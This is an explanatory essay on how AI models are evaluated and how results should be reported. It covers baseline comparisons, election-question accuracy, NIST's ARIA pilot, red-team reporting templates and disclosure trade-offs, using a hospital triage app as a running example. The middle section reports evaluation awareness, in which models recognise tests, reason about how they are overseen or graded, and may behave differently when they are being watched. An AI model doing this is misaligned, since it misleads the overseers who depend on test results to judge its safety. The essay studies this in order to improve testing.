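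In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested two well-known models, Geneformer and scGPT, on new tasks without any further training, which is called zero-shot use. In single-cell work, a researcher feeds in measurements of each cell and analyses the model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the cell. Zero-shot use matters for discovery because a researcher looking for unknown types of cell has no labelled examples to train on. The team found that both models could do worse than much simpler methods when used this way.

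*Machine learning predictions surpass individual mRNAs* reports a similar problem with scTranslator, a model that predicts a cell's protein levels from its gene activity. The model did poorly unless the researchers fine-tuned it on cells from the same experiment. This requirement removes much of the advantage of a general model, since older methods also need matched training data.

The sharpest dispute is over whether models can predict the effects of perturbations, which are experiments that deliberately change the activity of one or more genes. Accurate predictions could save a great deal of laboratory work. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven did better than the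 simple methods.

A baseline is a simple method that shows how well one can do without the ability under test. For two genes changed together, an obvious baseline adds up their separate effects:

predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

Suppose switching off gene A lowers the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching off gene B lowers it by 1. The baseline adds the two effects and predicts that switching off both genes will lower it by 3. If the experiment finds a drop of 3, a large model that predicted it did no better than addition. To be worth using over the baseline, the model has to predict some of the cases where the two genes interact and the drop is, for example, 6 or zero.

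If nobody has switched off a gene before, there is no separate measured effect to add to the prediction. *Systema* describes a simple baseline that averages gene activity across all the perturbed cells in the training data and predicts that average for every new gene. This can work well because cells may respond to many disturbances in much the same way. A model can then score highly by learning the common response, without learning anything about the particular gene.

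*Systema* compared such averages with three established methods, including scGPT, on ten datasets covering five cell lines, and found that the averages performed about as well as the methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning methods. Because several groups reached similar results independently, the results are unlikely to come from one team's mistake in running the models.

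The choice of measure matters almost as much as the baseline. If a perturbation changes 50 genes out of 10,000, predicting no change is correct for 99.5% of the genes. Scores based on the change in activity are much harder to inflate this way. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* therefore reports results for both activity levels and changes in activity.

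Defenders of the large models have used this point in their favour. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that foundation models do beat the baselines on the measures used in several recent benchmarks, and describes the question as undecided. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended application. That is good advice, provided that researchers choose before they see the results, because almost any model will win on some measure if there are enough to pick from.

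The failures also shouldn't be generalised to other tasks. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* compared ten models on eight tasks. Geneformer predicted gene function better than classical methods did, but the foundation models didn't beat specialised methods at removing differences between laboratory batches. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* argues that failing to predict perturbations is no evidence against a model's ability to label cells, and that success at labelling is no evidence that it can predict what an intervention will do.

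Both this paper and another review, *Virtual cells*, warn that even the favourable results may overstate how well models generalise. If researchers split their data at random, cells from the same experiment can end up in both the training and the test set. A cell line may also be missing from the fine-tuning data but present in the much larger pretraining data. Tests based on exam questions have the same contamination problem, but it is harder to spot here because the same experiment can appear in two databases under different names.

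The hospital needs a baseline as well. If nurses grade 70% of its messages "see a doctor this week", an app that always gives that answer is 70% accurate but useless. A better baseline would be a short list of rules, such as calling an ambulance for any message that mentions chest pain with sweating or breathlessness. If the app can't beat those rules on the serious cases, the hospital has no good reason to prefer it.

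### Voters' questions and the interface in dispute

Chatbots also answer questions that their makers know will come up, such as how to vote. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models a total of 2,400 questions in June 2026, before the American midterm elections. They chose ten states, many with recent changes to their voting rules. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five that contained a false or misleading claim, such as one about fraud, and asked them all in English and Spanish. A language model looked for possible errors, and then seven analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official information.

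| Model | Accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

Overall, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% of the English answers were correct but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline. Each percentage in the table is based on 150 questions, each asked once. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the rest is too large for that.

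The six models handled misleading questions far better than ordinary ones. They usually refuted the false claim, and none endorsed it more than 4% of the time, but about one in eight answers to ordinary questions could have misled a voter. Testing only for election lies would therefore have made all six look fairly safe. The models refuted false claims about as often in Spanish as in English, but the share of accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions fell from 71% to 55%. A hospital with Spanish-speaking patients could likewise overestimate a model's safety if it translated only its red-team cases.

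De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through the companies' interfaces for software developers, with web search switched on. They acknowledge that the consumer apps may have extra instructions and safeguards, so voters may see different answers. Companies have used this difference to dismiss unwelcome results. In 2024, election experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Meta called the test "meaningless" because it used a developer interface.

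Meta had a point about what voters see, and the difference between the consumer app and the developer interface has since become more concrete. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that voting information from the organisation Democracy Works was now available directly in ChatGPT. A test through the developer interface in June couldn't have measured the effect of that addition. But "meaningless" goes too far, because thousands of businesses build products on these interfaces. The hospital is one of them, so the developer interface is the relevant one for it. A good result for the consumer app might depend on safeguards that the hospital's own app lacks.

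Adding a trusted source doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six popular chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted partnerships that supplied reliable election information, but significant errors remained, often because the chatbots cited unreliable websites.

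Consumer products can also change during a test, leaving researchers measuring a different product from the one they started with. While States United's *AI and Elections* study was under way, Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others.

### NIST's three ways of testing the same application

The voting studies suggest that ordinary questions and hostile ones reveal different faults. NIST built its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme around that idea. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm that an application can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

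Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. An application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot (which stood in for private or dangerous information), plan meals around a person's diet, or give travel advice without inventing places. Withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules, so an application couldn't pass by refusing everything.

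Trained annotators then judged the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined both into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The table shows the scores for three of the applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming, annotators | Field testing, annotators | Field testing, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
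| Television | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. Within each row, though, the prepared prompts gave quite different results from the conversations with people. The prompts made the travel application look almost free of risk and the meal planner look alarming.

The meal planner's high score is based on only eight prompts, and some of them were odd. One asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". An application that handled such requests badly might still work well for people planning dinner. The travel application's excellent score is just as unreliable, because it is based on only five prompts. A short list of prepared prompts can make an application look better or worse than it is in real use.

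The users also disagreed with the annotators about risk. Those planning meals saw less of it, while those asking about television saw more. A user can tell whether an answer spoiled a plot twist, but may not notice that a recipe contains gluten. For the same reason, the hospital can't rely on patients' satisfaction to show that its advice was safe.

In 111 of 741 judgments (15%), the annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule, even though NIST had designed the tasks to be simple. This suggests that the hospital will need a way to settle the cases its nurses can't decide.

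Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance. ARIA still calculates an overall score, which for these three applications equals the worst of the three levels. This is a cautious choice, because averaging would have let a good result in one kind of test hide a bad one in another.

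The pilot demonstrates a method but is too small to show that field testing predicts harm better than the alternatives. NIST still plans to work on measuring the uncertainty in the scores. The pilot is useful to the hospital mainly for its design, in which different kinds of testers try the same application and the same annotators judge all the conversations.

### Whether a model behaves the same when it isn't being tested

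All these comparisons depend on the model treating a test like any other request. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It cites cases involving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

A simple formula shows why this could matter. Let a be the share of cases in which the model believes it is being tested, f₁ its failure rate in those cases and f₂ its failure rate in the others. Then:

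overall failure rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Suppose a model never fails when it classifies an input as a test and fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test cases, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the failure rate in real use will be 9.5%. Adding more test cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference, because the model would recognise those too.

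Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who forecast failure rates by having a new model continue old conversations, also measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each one. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

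A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it is being overseen or graded.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
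| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |

Scheming here means pursuing hidden goals. The figures are strong evidence that alignment tests prompt unusual reasoning in a model, but weaker evidence that they change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that thoughts about being tested were judged to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but a program made that judgment by reading the model's reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so a rate of 0% doesn't prove that it never noticed one.

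*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, concludes pessimistically that test results are evidence only of behaviour in conditions similar to the test. Strictly, that is true of every test, including one that no model could recognise. The results still have value because testers can make the conditions more similar to real use. The last row of the table shows that this works. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, all three signs of awareness were about as rare as in actual use.

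Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for the hospital than for a developer looking for hidden goals, because the hospital's app will mostly fail through missing information or poor judgement, and recognising a test fixes neither. But a model might well be more careful with "a 58-year-old man presents with crushing chest pain", which sounds like an exam, than with "chest a bit tight lol". If the nurses write all the test messages in the exam style, the app may look safer than it is. Using real messages avoids this, as long as they reach the model in exactly the form the live app would send them.

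### Building tests from real traffic

Forecasts based on real messages can still be wrong if the rest of the test system differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of error in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. People's conversations might have changed since the old ones were recorded, and the test software might not have behaved like the live product. They had GPT-5.4 continue both old conversations and its own recent ones in the same test software, then compared the results with each other and with actual use.

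The largest errors, including the 21-fold miss on pretended searches, arose mainly because the test software differed from the live product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The hospital should therefore replay its messages through the complete app, including the real guideline search, instead of sending them straight to the model.

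That becomes difficult once a model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools by generating plausible responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

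To measure realism, the team showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without extra help for the simulator, the third model picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. With these, the third model picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected by chance.

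The result is impressive, but the judge was GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still find differences. The team also used only sessions for which it had the complete code. If the hospital lets its app book appointments, it could build something similar with a copy of last month's calendar, where a mistaken booking would do no harm.

Real traffic also has to include the users a forecast is meant to cover. OpenAI based its ChatGPT forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the developer interface. These exclusions rule out an app like the hospital's, so even a very accurate ChatGPT forecast would not cover its patients.

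## What a transparent assessment protocol must report

The hospital can tell that OpenAI's forecasts don't cover its patients only because OpenAI published a list of the conversations it left out. Anyone who repurposes a model depends on details like this, because the original testers had another use in mind and couldn't know which details would matter later. A good assessment protocol reports these details in order, starting with the claim and ending with the uses that the test doesn't cover.

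### Three attempts at a standard

The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation (how the testers drew out the model's abilities), the results, a comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns partial credit on a criterion for a minimum of detail and full credit for more. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a weak test can score well if its makers describe it fully enough for readers to see that it is weak.

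NIST published a broader draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments on it until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers benchmarks that software can run and score. Its three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote this voluntary guidance for technical staff at any organisation that tests AI, including organisations that only deploy it, so the hospital's developers are among its intended readers.

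The third attempt is international. It comes from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agree. Among other things, evaluators should fix their objective before they start, publish enough for others to repeat the test, state the uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, what to keep secret, or how to test a complete AI system as opposed to a model.

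In July the network followed this with a practical guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. The guide does not cover red teaming, the special problems of agents or how to interpret results. The official guidance therefore offers the least help where the hospital needs it most, in testing a whole app, attacking it and deciding what somebody else's results mean for its patients.

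### The claim and the system

A claim is useful to an outsider only if some result could have refuted it. A test could refute the claim that a model "chooses the right one of four urgency levels for at least 85% of adults' messages", but not the claim that it has "strong medical reasoning". STREAM requires a report to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before the test and to list what the definition excludes. If the model's maker doesn't define the term this way, the hospital can't tell whether "medical reasoning" includes judging urgency. This matters because Bean and colleagues found that models were far better at naming an illness than at judging how urgent it was.

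The claim should also describe the kind of use. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, distinguishes a user who asks once from one who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways to get a forbidden answer. A patient usually asks once. A low failure rate under hundreds of hostile attempts may be reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails a patient who asks once, which is what the hospital needs to know.

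A model's name doesn't fully identify the system, because two companies can offer the same open model with noticeably different abilities. One may have compressed the weights, for example, or may limit how much text the model can read at once. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to record the provider, the version, the settings, the exact test code and whether the safeguards were on. If a report omits the safeguards, the hospital can't tell whether good behaviour came from the model or from a filter that the hospital's app may lack. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested only with safeguards on may look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

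Even a precise version number lets others repeat a test only while the model is available. Saban, who compared attacks on browser and coding agents, had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of two earlier studies. Anthropic retired the model before the work was finished, so Saban could not make the direct comparison.

### The items and their source

To judge whether a result applies to a new domain, a reader needs to know where the test items came from and when, which languages they are in, how the testers chose them and how many there were of each kind. A benchmark's name often leaves out most of this. *Evaluation Cards* cites the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the original source, that score is for the advanced problems in one 500-item version. Similarly, a "medical" score could come mostly from questions about drug doses, with very few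 about new symptoms.

Dates matter because some correct answers change over time, so a test written three years ago could mark an up-to-date reply as wrong. ISED's example is a question about who is prime minister of Canada. For the hospital, it might be which clinic opens on Sundays or whether a medicine is still on sale.

When test questions are private, readers must rely entirely on the description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and described its subject in general terms. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action. One sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would have shown which, while keeping nearly the whole test private. The number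 of questions also helps readers judge how precise a score is. With 33 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

The most serious gap in reporting is how much a developer's training data overlaps with its tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored disclosed this adequately. Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination by writing new test items, but only the developer can search the training data directly.

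### The test setup and the effort spent

A protocol must report the instructions, tools, memory, number of attempts and computing budget, because these can change a score as much as a new model does. In an extreme case, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 30 points between two setups. A reader who doesn't know the setup can't tell whether an app with a different one will do as well.

The hospital should look for test settings that resemble its own. NAAIMES notes that more reasoning effort generally improves results at a higher cost, and that the number of attempts matters when a test counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A patient gets one reply and won't wait ten minutes for it, so the hospital needs the success rate on a single quick attempt.

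NAAIMES recommends scoring every model identically, but allows evaluators to adapt the instructions to each model when they want to know the most it can do. The hospital, however, needs to know how the model performs with the hospital's own instructions, so a result that took an expert two weeks of tuning would be too optimistic. The protocol should therefore report how much effort went into tuning, including the settings that the testers tried and discarded.

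### The scoring

Without the scoring rule, a reader can't tell what a point means. NAAIMES and STREAM both cover automated judges, and STREAM calls for reporting which model did the judging, how it graded and whether anyone compared its grades with people's. A judge whose grades match doctors' grades on essays about heart disease may still be poor at judging urgency, so the hospital needs to know what kind of answers the comparison used.

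The answer format can even hide progress. OpenAI's report on o3 used a virology test in which the model picked one option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio's recommendation came after the report. But as Reed and colleagues argue, a reader also needs to know how the choice might affect the result. If the hospital had relied on the easier format, it could have seen no reason to prefer the newer model.

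Assessors must also report a baseline for each score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts had answered a harder version of one of the six, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, a reader who knows that a model performs about as well as experts could reach very different conclusions about its risk than one who knows only that it beats last year's model.

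### The analysis, and results left in the drawer

The analysis should give the number of items, the number of runs and an interval around every important score. In ISED's example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A hospital could reasonably choose the cheaper model, but only if the report shows how uncertain the scores are.

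A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct, if the developer ran more tests than it published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study when they warn that developers might one day report safety tests just as selectively.

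Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If k such versions have scores that vary independently around the same true value, with standard error s, then:

expected best score = true value + s × e(k)

Here e(k) is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Suppose the hospital tries ten sets of instructions, each on its own sample of 600 messages, and all ten are really 85% accurate. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the winner will look about 2.2 points better than it is. Testing all ten on the same messages reduces this exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The reduction comes from their scores tending to rise and fall together.

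Testing the winning setup on items that weren't used to choose it removes the selection bias. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the items into three sets. Evaluators use a handful for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30%, which they don't look at until tuning is over, for the final score.

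The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb, and they would work badly for the hospital. A fifth of its 600 messages is 120. Even if the app handled all 120 safely, its failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 2.5%. The hospital should tune on its older messages and save all 600 for the final test.

### The decision rule and the uses left out

A decision rule states in advance which results will lead to release, delay or more testing. If the model's maker chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores, a pass means little. Readers in other fields also need to see the rule, because acceptable risk varies by use. One seriously wrong answer in 500 might be tolerable for a recipe app but not for an app that tells people whether to go to hospital or rest at home.

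STREAM goes further than most checklists here. It calls for reports to state what evidence would overturn their conclusions, whether the developer committed to those conditions beforehand, how long people had to study the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed. The last two could be embarrassing to publish, but readers should weigh a conclusion differently if three experts disputed it for a month than if a single team reached it overnight.

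The list of uses not covered should separate three cases that reports tend to merge: uses the testers never tried, uses they tried with poor results, and uses the maker forbids for legal or commercial reasons. "Not intended for medical advice" could mean any of these. A hospital can test the model on medical advice if nobody has tried it, but if the maker tried it and the model did badly, the hospital should see those results before spending any money.

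### How much published reports leave out

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. Some of its criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 normally apply to one test. At least one report gave the minimum detail about at least one test for 16 of these criteria, and at least one received full credit for eight of those 16. No report met the remaining seven of the 23, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating concrete conditions that would refute the conclusions.

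Individual tests did much worse than this combined total. The best-described test in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Tests in OpenAI's o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 to 11 of 20. The comparison is weaker because all three of its authors also helped to write STREAM, and because the companies published their reports before the checklist existed. But the authors did send their judgments to the companies for comment. Even if some of the scores are wrong, each company left out details that another had published, so commercial secrecy can't explain all the gaps.

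*Evaluation Cards* proposes a reporting format and presents a tool that collects results from public databases and leaderboards and flags missing information. The tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was missing from 93.9%, and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. Every record of an agent test lacked the plan and the limits of the evaluation.

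For the 180 model-benchmark pairs on which both developers and outsiders had published results, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check one source against another. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold does not account for chance variation, which may explain some of these differences.

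These figures probably overstate how much developers have withheld. If a company gave its temperature setting in a PDF and the database didn't record it, the tool counts it as missing. The finding that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation also partly reflects the tool's coverage. The tool takes much of that documentation from automatically written summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Still, a setting that nobody can find is missing for practical purposes, and a hospital has even less time to search through PDFs than the researchers did.

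The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than individual results. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues awarded each company up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

IBM had the highest score in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. The fall in the average score is an imprecise measure of growing secrecy because the 2025 edition changed the criteria and added new companies, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the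 computing power and energy it used for training, but it no longer did so in 2025.

Companies usually publish their test results but, according to the index, disclose too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, but business customers may also be asking for more of it. If so, a hospital has some influence over disclosure before it signs a contract.

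### Reporting red-team results

A red-teaming report must state the number of attempts, even if it also gives the failure rate as a percentage. If a company reports only that its red team "found no harmful answers", readers can't work out how high the true failure rate could still be. One failure in 50 attempts and 100 in 5,000 are both 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11% in the first case and only 2.4% in the second.

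Kaur, whose method for weighing null results relies on such counts, proposes a template with 22 fields, to be completed separately for each kind of harm. These are the ones that matter most to someone with a new use in mind:

| Field | What the reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm and threat model | Whether the testers looked for the reader's problem at all |
| Unit of a trial | Whether "100 attempts" means 100 separate tests or one long campaign |
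| Number of trials and of failures | How high the true failure rate could be |
| Answers sampled per prompt, and how far related prompts agree | How much independent evidence there is |
| Success against a model known to have the fault | Whether the red team could have found the fault |
| Success against an acceptable model | Whether the red team also raises false alarms |
| Success with reworded prompts and new kinds of attack | Whether the result holds beyond the attacks that were tried |
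| Distance from real use | Whether the test resembles the reader's users |
| Claim the result supports | How much the developer is entitled to say |

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on one another. The sample is small, and Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately, but the finding is remarkable because counting trials takes almost no effort.

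Kaur is too optimistic in saying that the template requires no data beyond what a laboratory already has. The counts are easy to report, but to fill in the two success rates, a developer has to run the red team against reference models, and Kaur admits that the rate for an acceptable model is hard to estimate. Measuring the distance from real use is even harder, as Kaur found when looking for a public collection of real attacks. Developers should publish the counts now and mark the other fields "not measured", which would still be more informative than the usual sentence.

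A successful attack also needs a full record. Saban audited six studies of attacks on agents that use a computer. According to the paper's text, four of the six tested a model that is no longer available and never released the exact wording of their best attacks. The paper's table gives a different breakdown, with two results marked as not reproducible, three as partly reproducible and one as reproducible only with the released attacking model. By either count, an outsider can't fully regenerate any of the six results from the published materials. Without the original wording, nobody can tell whether Saban's handwritten versions failed in the browser because the newer models had improved or because the new wording was weaker.

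### A short protocol for the hospital

A useful protocol can fit on one page. This one is invented, and the hospital would have filled it in before the final test.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For adults writing in English, the app gives a level below "call an ambulance" in at most 2% of emergencies |
| System | App version 2.3, the model version of 4 September, the third round of fine-tuning, guideline search on |
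| Items | 600 messages drawn at random from last winter and 300 emergencies from the last three winters, one per patient, none used for fine-tuning |
| Test setup and effort | The complete app, the patient's exact words, one reply, no follow-up questions; four earlier sets of instructions tried on other messages |
| Scoring | Two nurses grade each message without seeing the app's reply, and a third settles disagreements |
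| Analysis | Emergencies missed, with an exact 95% upper bound; accuracy on the 600 messages, compared with a short list of fixed rules |
| Red team | Two separate campaigns by different nurses, who had never seen the app; the same method found a planted fault in 8 of 10 trial campaigns and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 |
| Decision rule | Release only if the app misses at most one of the 300 emergencies, tells none of those patients to stay home, beats the fixed rules and has no confirmed red-team failure |
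| Not covered | Children, other languages, photographs, later versions of the app, and what patients do after reading the reply |

The limit is one missed emergency because one miss in 300 gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6%, below the promised 2%. With two misses, the bound rises to 2.1%. The hospital needs the separate set of emergencies because a random sample of 600 messages might contain fewer than 20, far too few to support the claim.

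Suppose the app passes and neither red-team campaign finds anything. If the probability of a fault of the kind that was planted was 50% beforehand, it falls to 18% after one clean campaign and about 5% after two, provided that the campaigns were independent.

Other people can now use the result without contacting the hospital. A children's clinic can see from the last row that the result doesn't apply to it. Another hospital that wants the app to ask follow-up questions can see that nobody has tested this. A hospital with similar patients, the same version and the same guidelines has reason to take the result seriously, though it should check how its own mix of complaints compares. The table also shows that some of the emergencies are three winters old, a weakness the hospital might have preferred to leave out.

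### Openness against secrecy

The strongest argument against publishing more is that it can ruin a test. If the hospital put its 900 messages online, the next model might be trained on them and score well from memory. Publishing the exact text of a successful attack could also help someone use it against a product that is still vulnerable. Companies therefore have good reasons to withhold some test items and attacks.

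But those reasons apply to very little of what is missing. Reporting a temperature setting, a denominator or the number of nurses who graded the answers can't contaminate a training set and is of almost no use to an attacker. Most of the gaps that *Evaluation Cards* and Kaur counted are details of this kind, which can be published without harm. The test items and the attacks themselves are harder to disclose, and there are three main proposals for handling them.

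One option is to keep the whole test secret and let a trusted body run it. NIST launched such a programme, AITE, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will test models on data they haven't been exposed to, starting with models that handle both images and text. This is probably the best protection against memorised answers, and it gives every company the same test. However, readers can't examine the questions, so they have to trust NIST's account of what the test measures. Mistakes in a secret answer key are also less likely to be noticed.

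It is also difficult to keep the test questions secret. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it receives the questions and could keep a copy, but it doesn't want to hand its model to the examiner either. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of commercial systems has to protect both sides' secrets, and looks to cryptography and special hardware for solutions. Even if the questions stayed completely secret, developers could still learn their general type and imitate it, as the makers of ARC-AGI found.

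A second proposal is staged disclosure, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. ISED suggests three levels: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developers who have to fix the problem. Under STREAM, a developer can leave dangerous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about them. The statement matters because companies have abused secrecy before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

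Staged disclosure suits weapons research but serves the hospital badly. A downstream developer would probably get only the public version, because it isn't an oversight body and can't repair the general model. Yet it may need to know how the model failed on vague descriptions of chest pain. A fourth level of disclosure would help, letting paying customers read the relevant findings under a confidentiality agreement. A company that lets customers build medical products on its model would have difficulty explaining why they can't see the model's medical failures.

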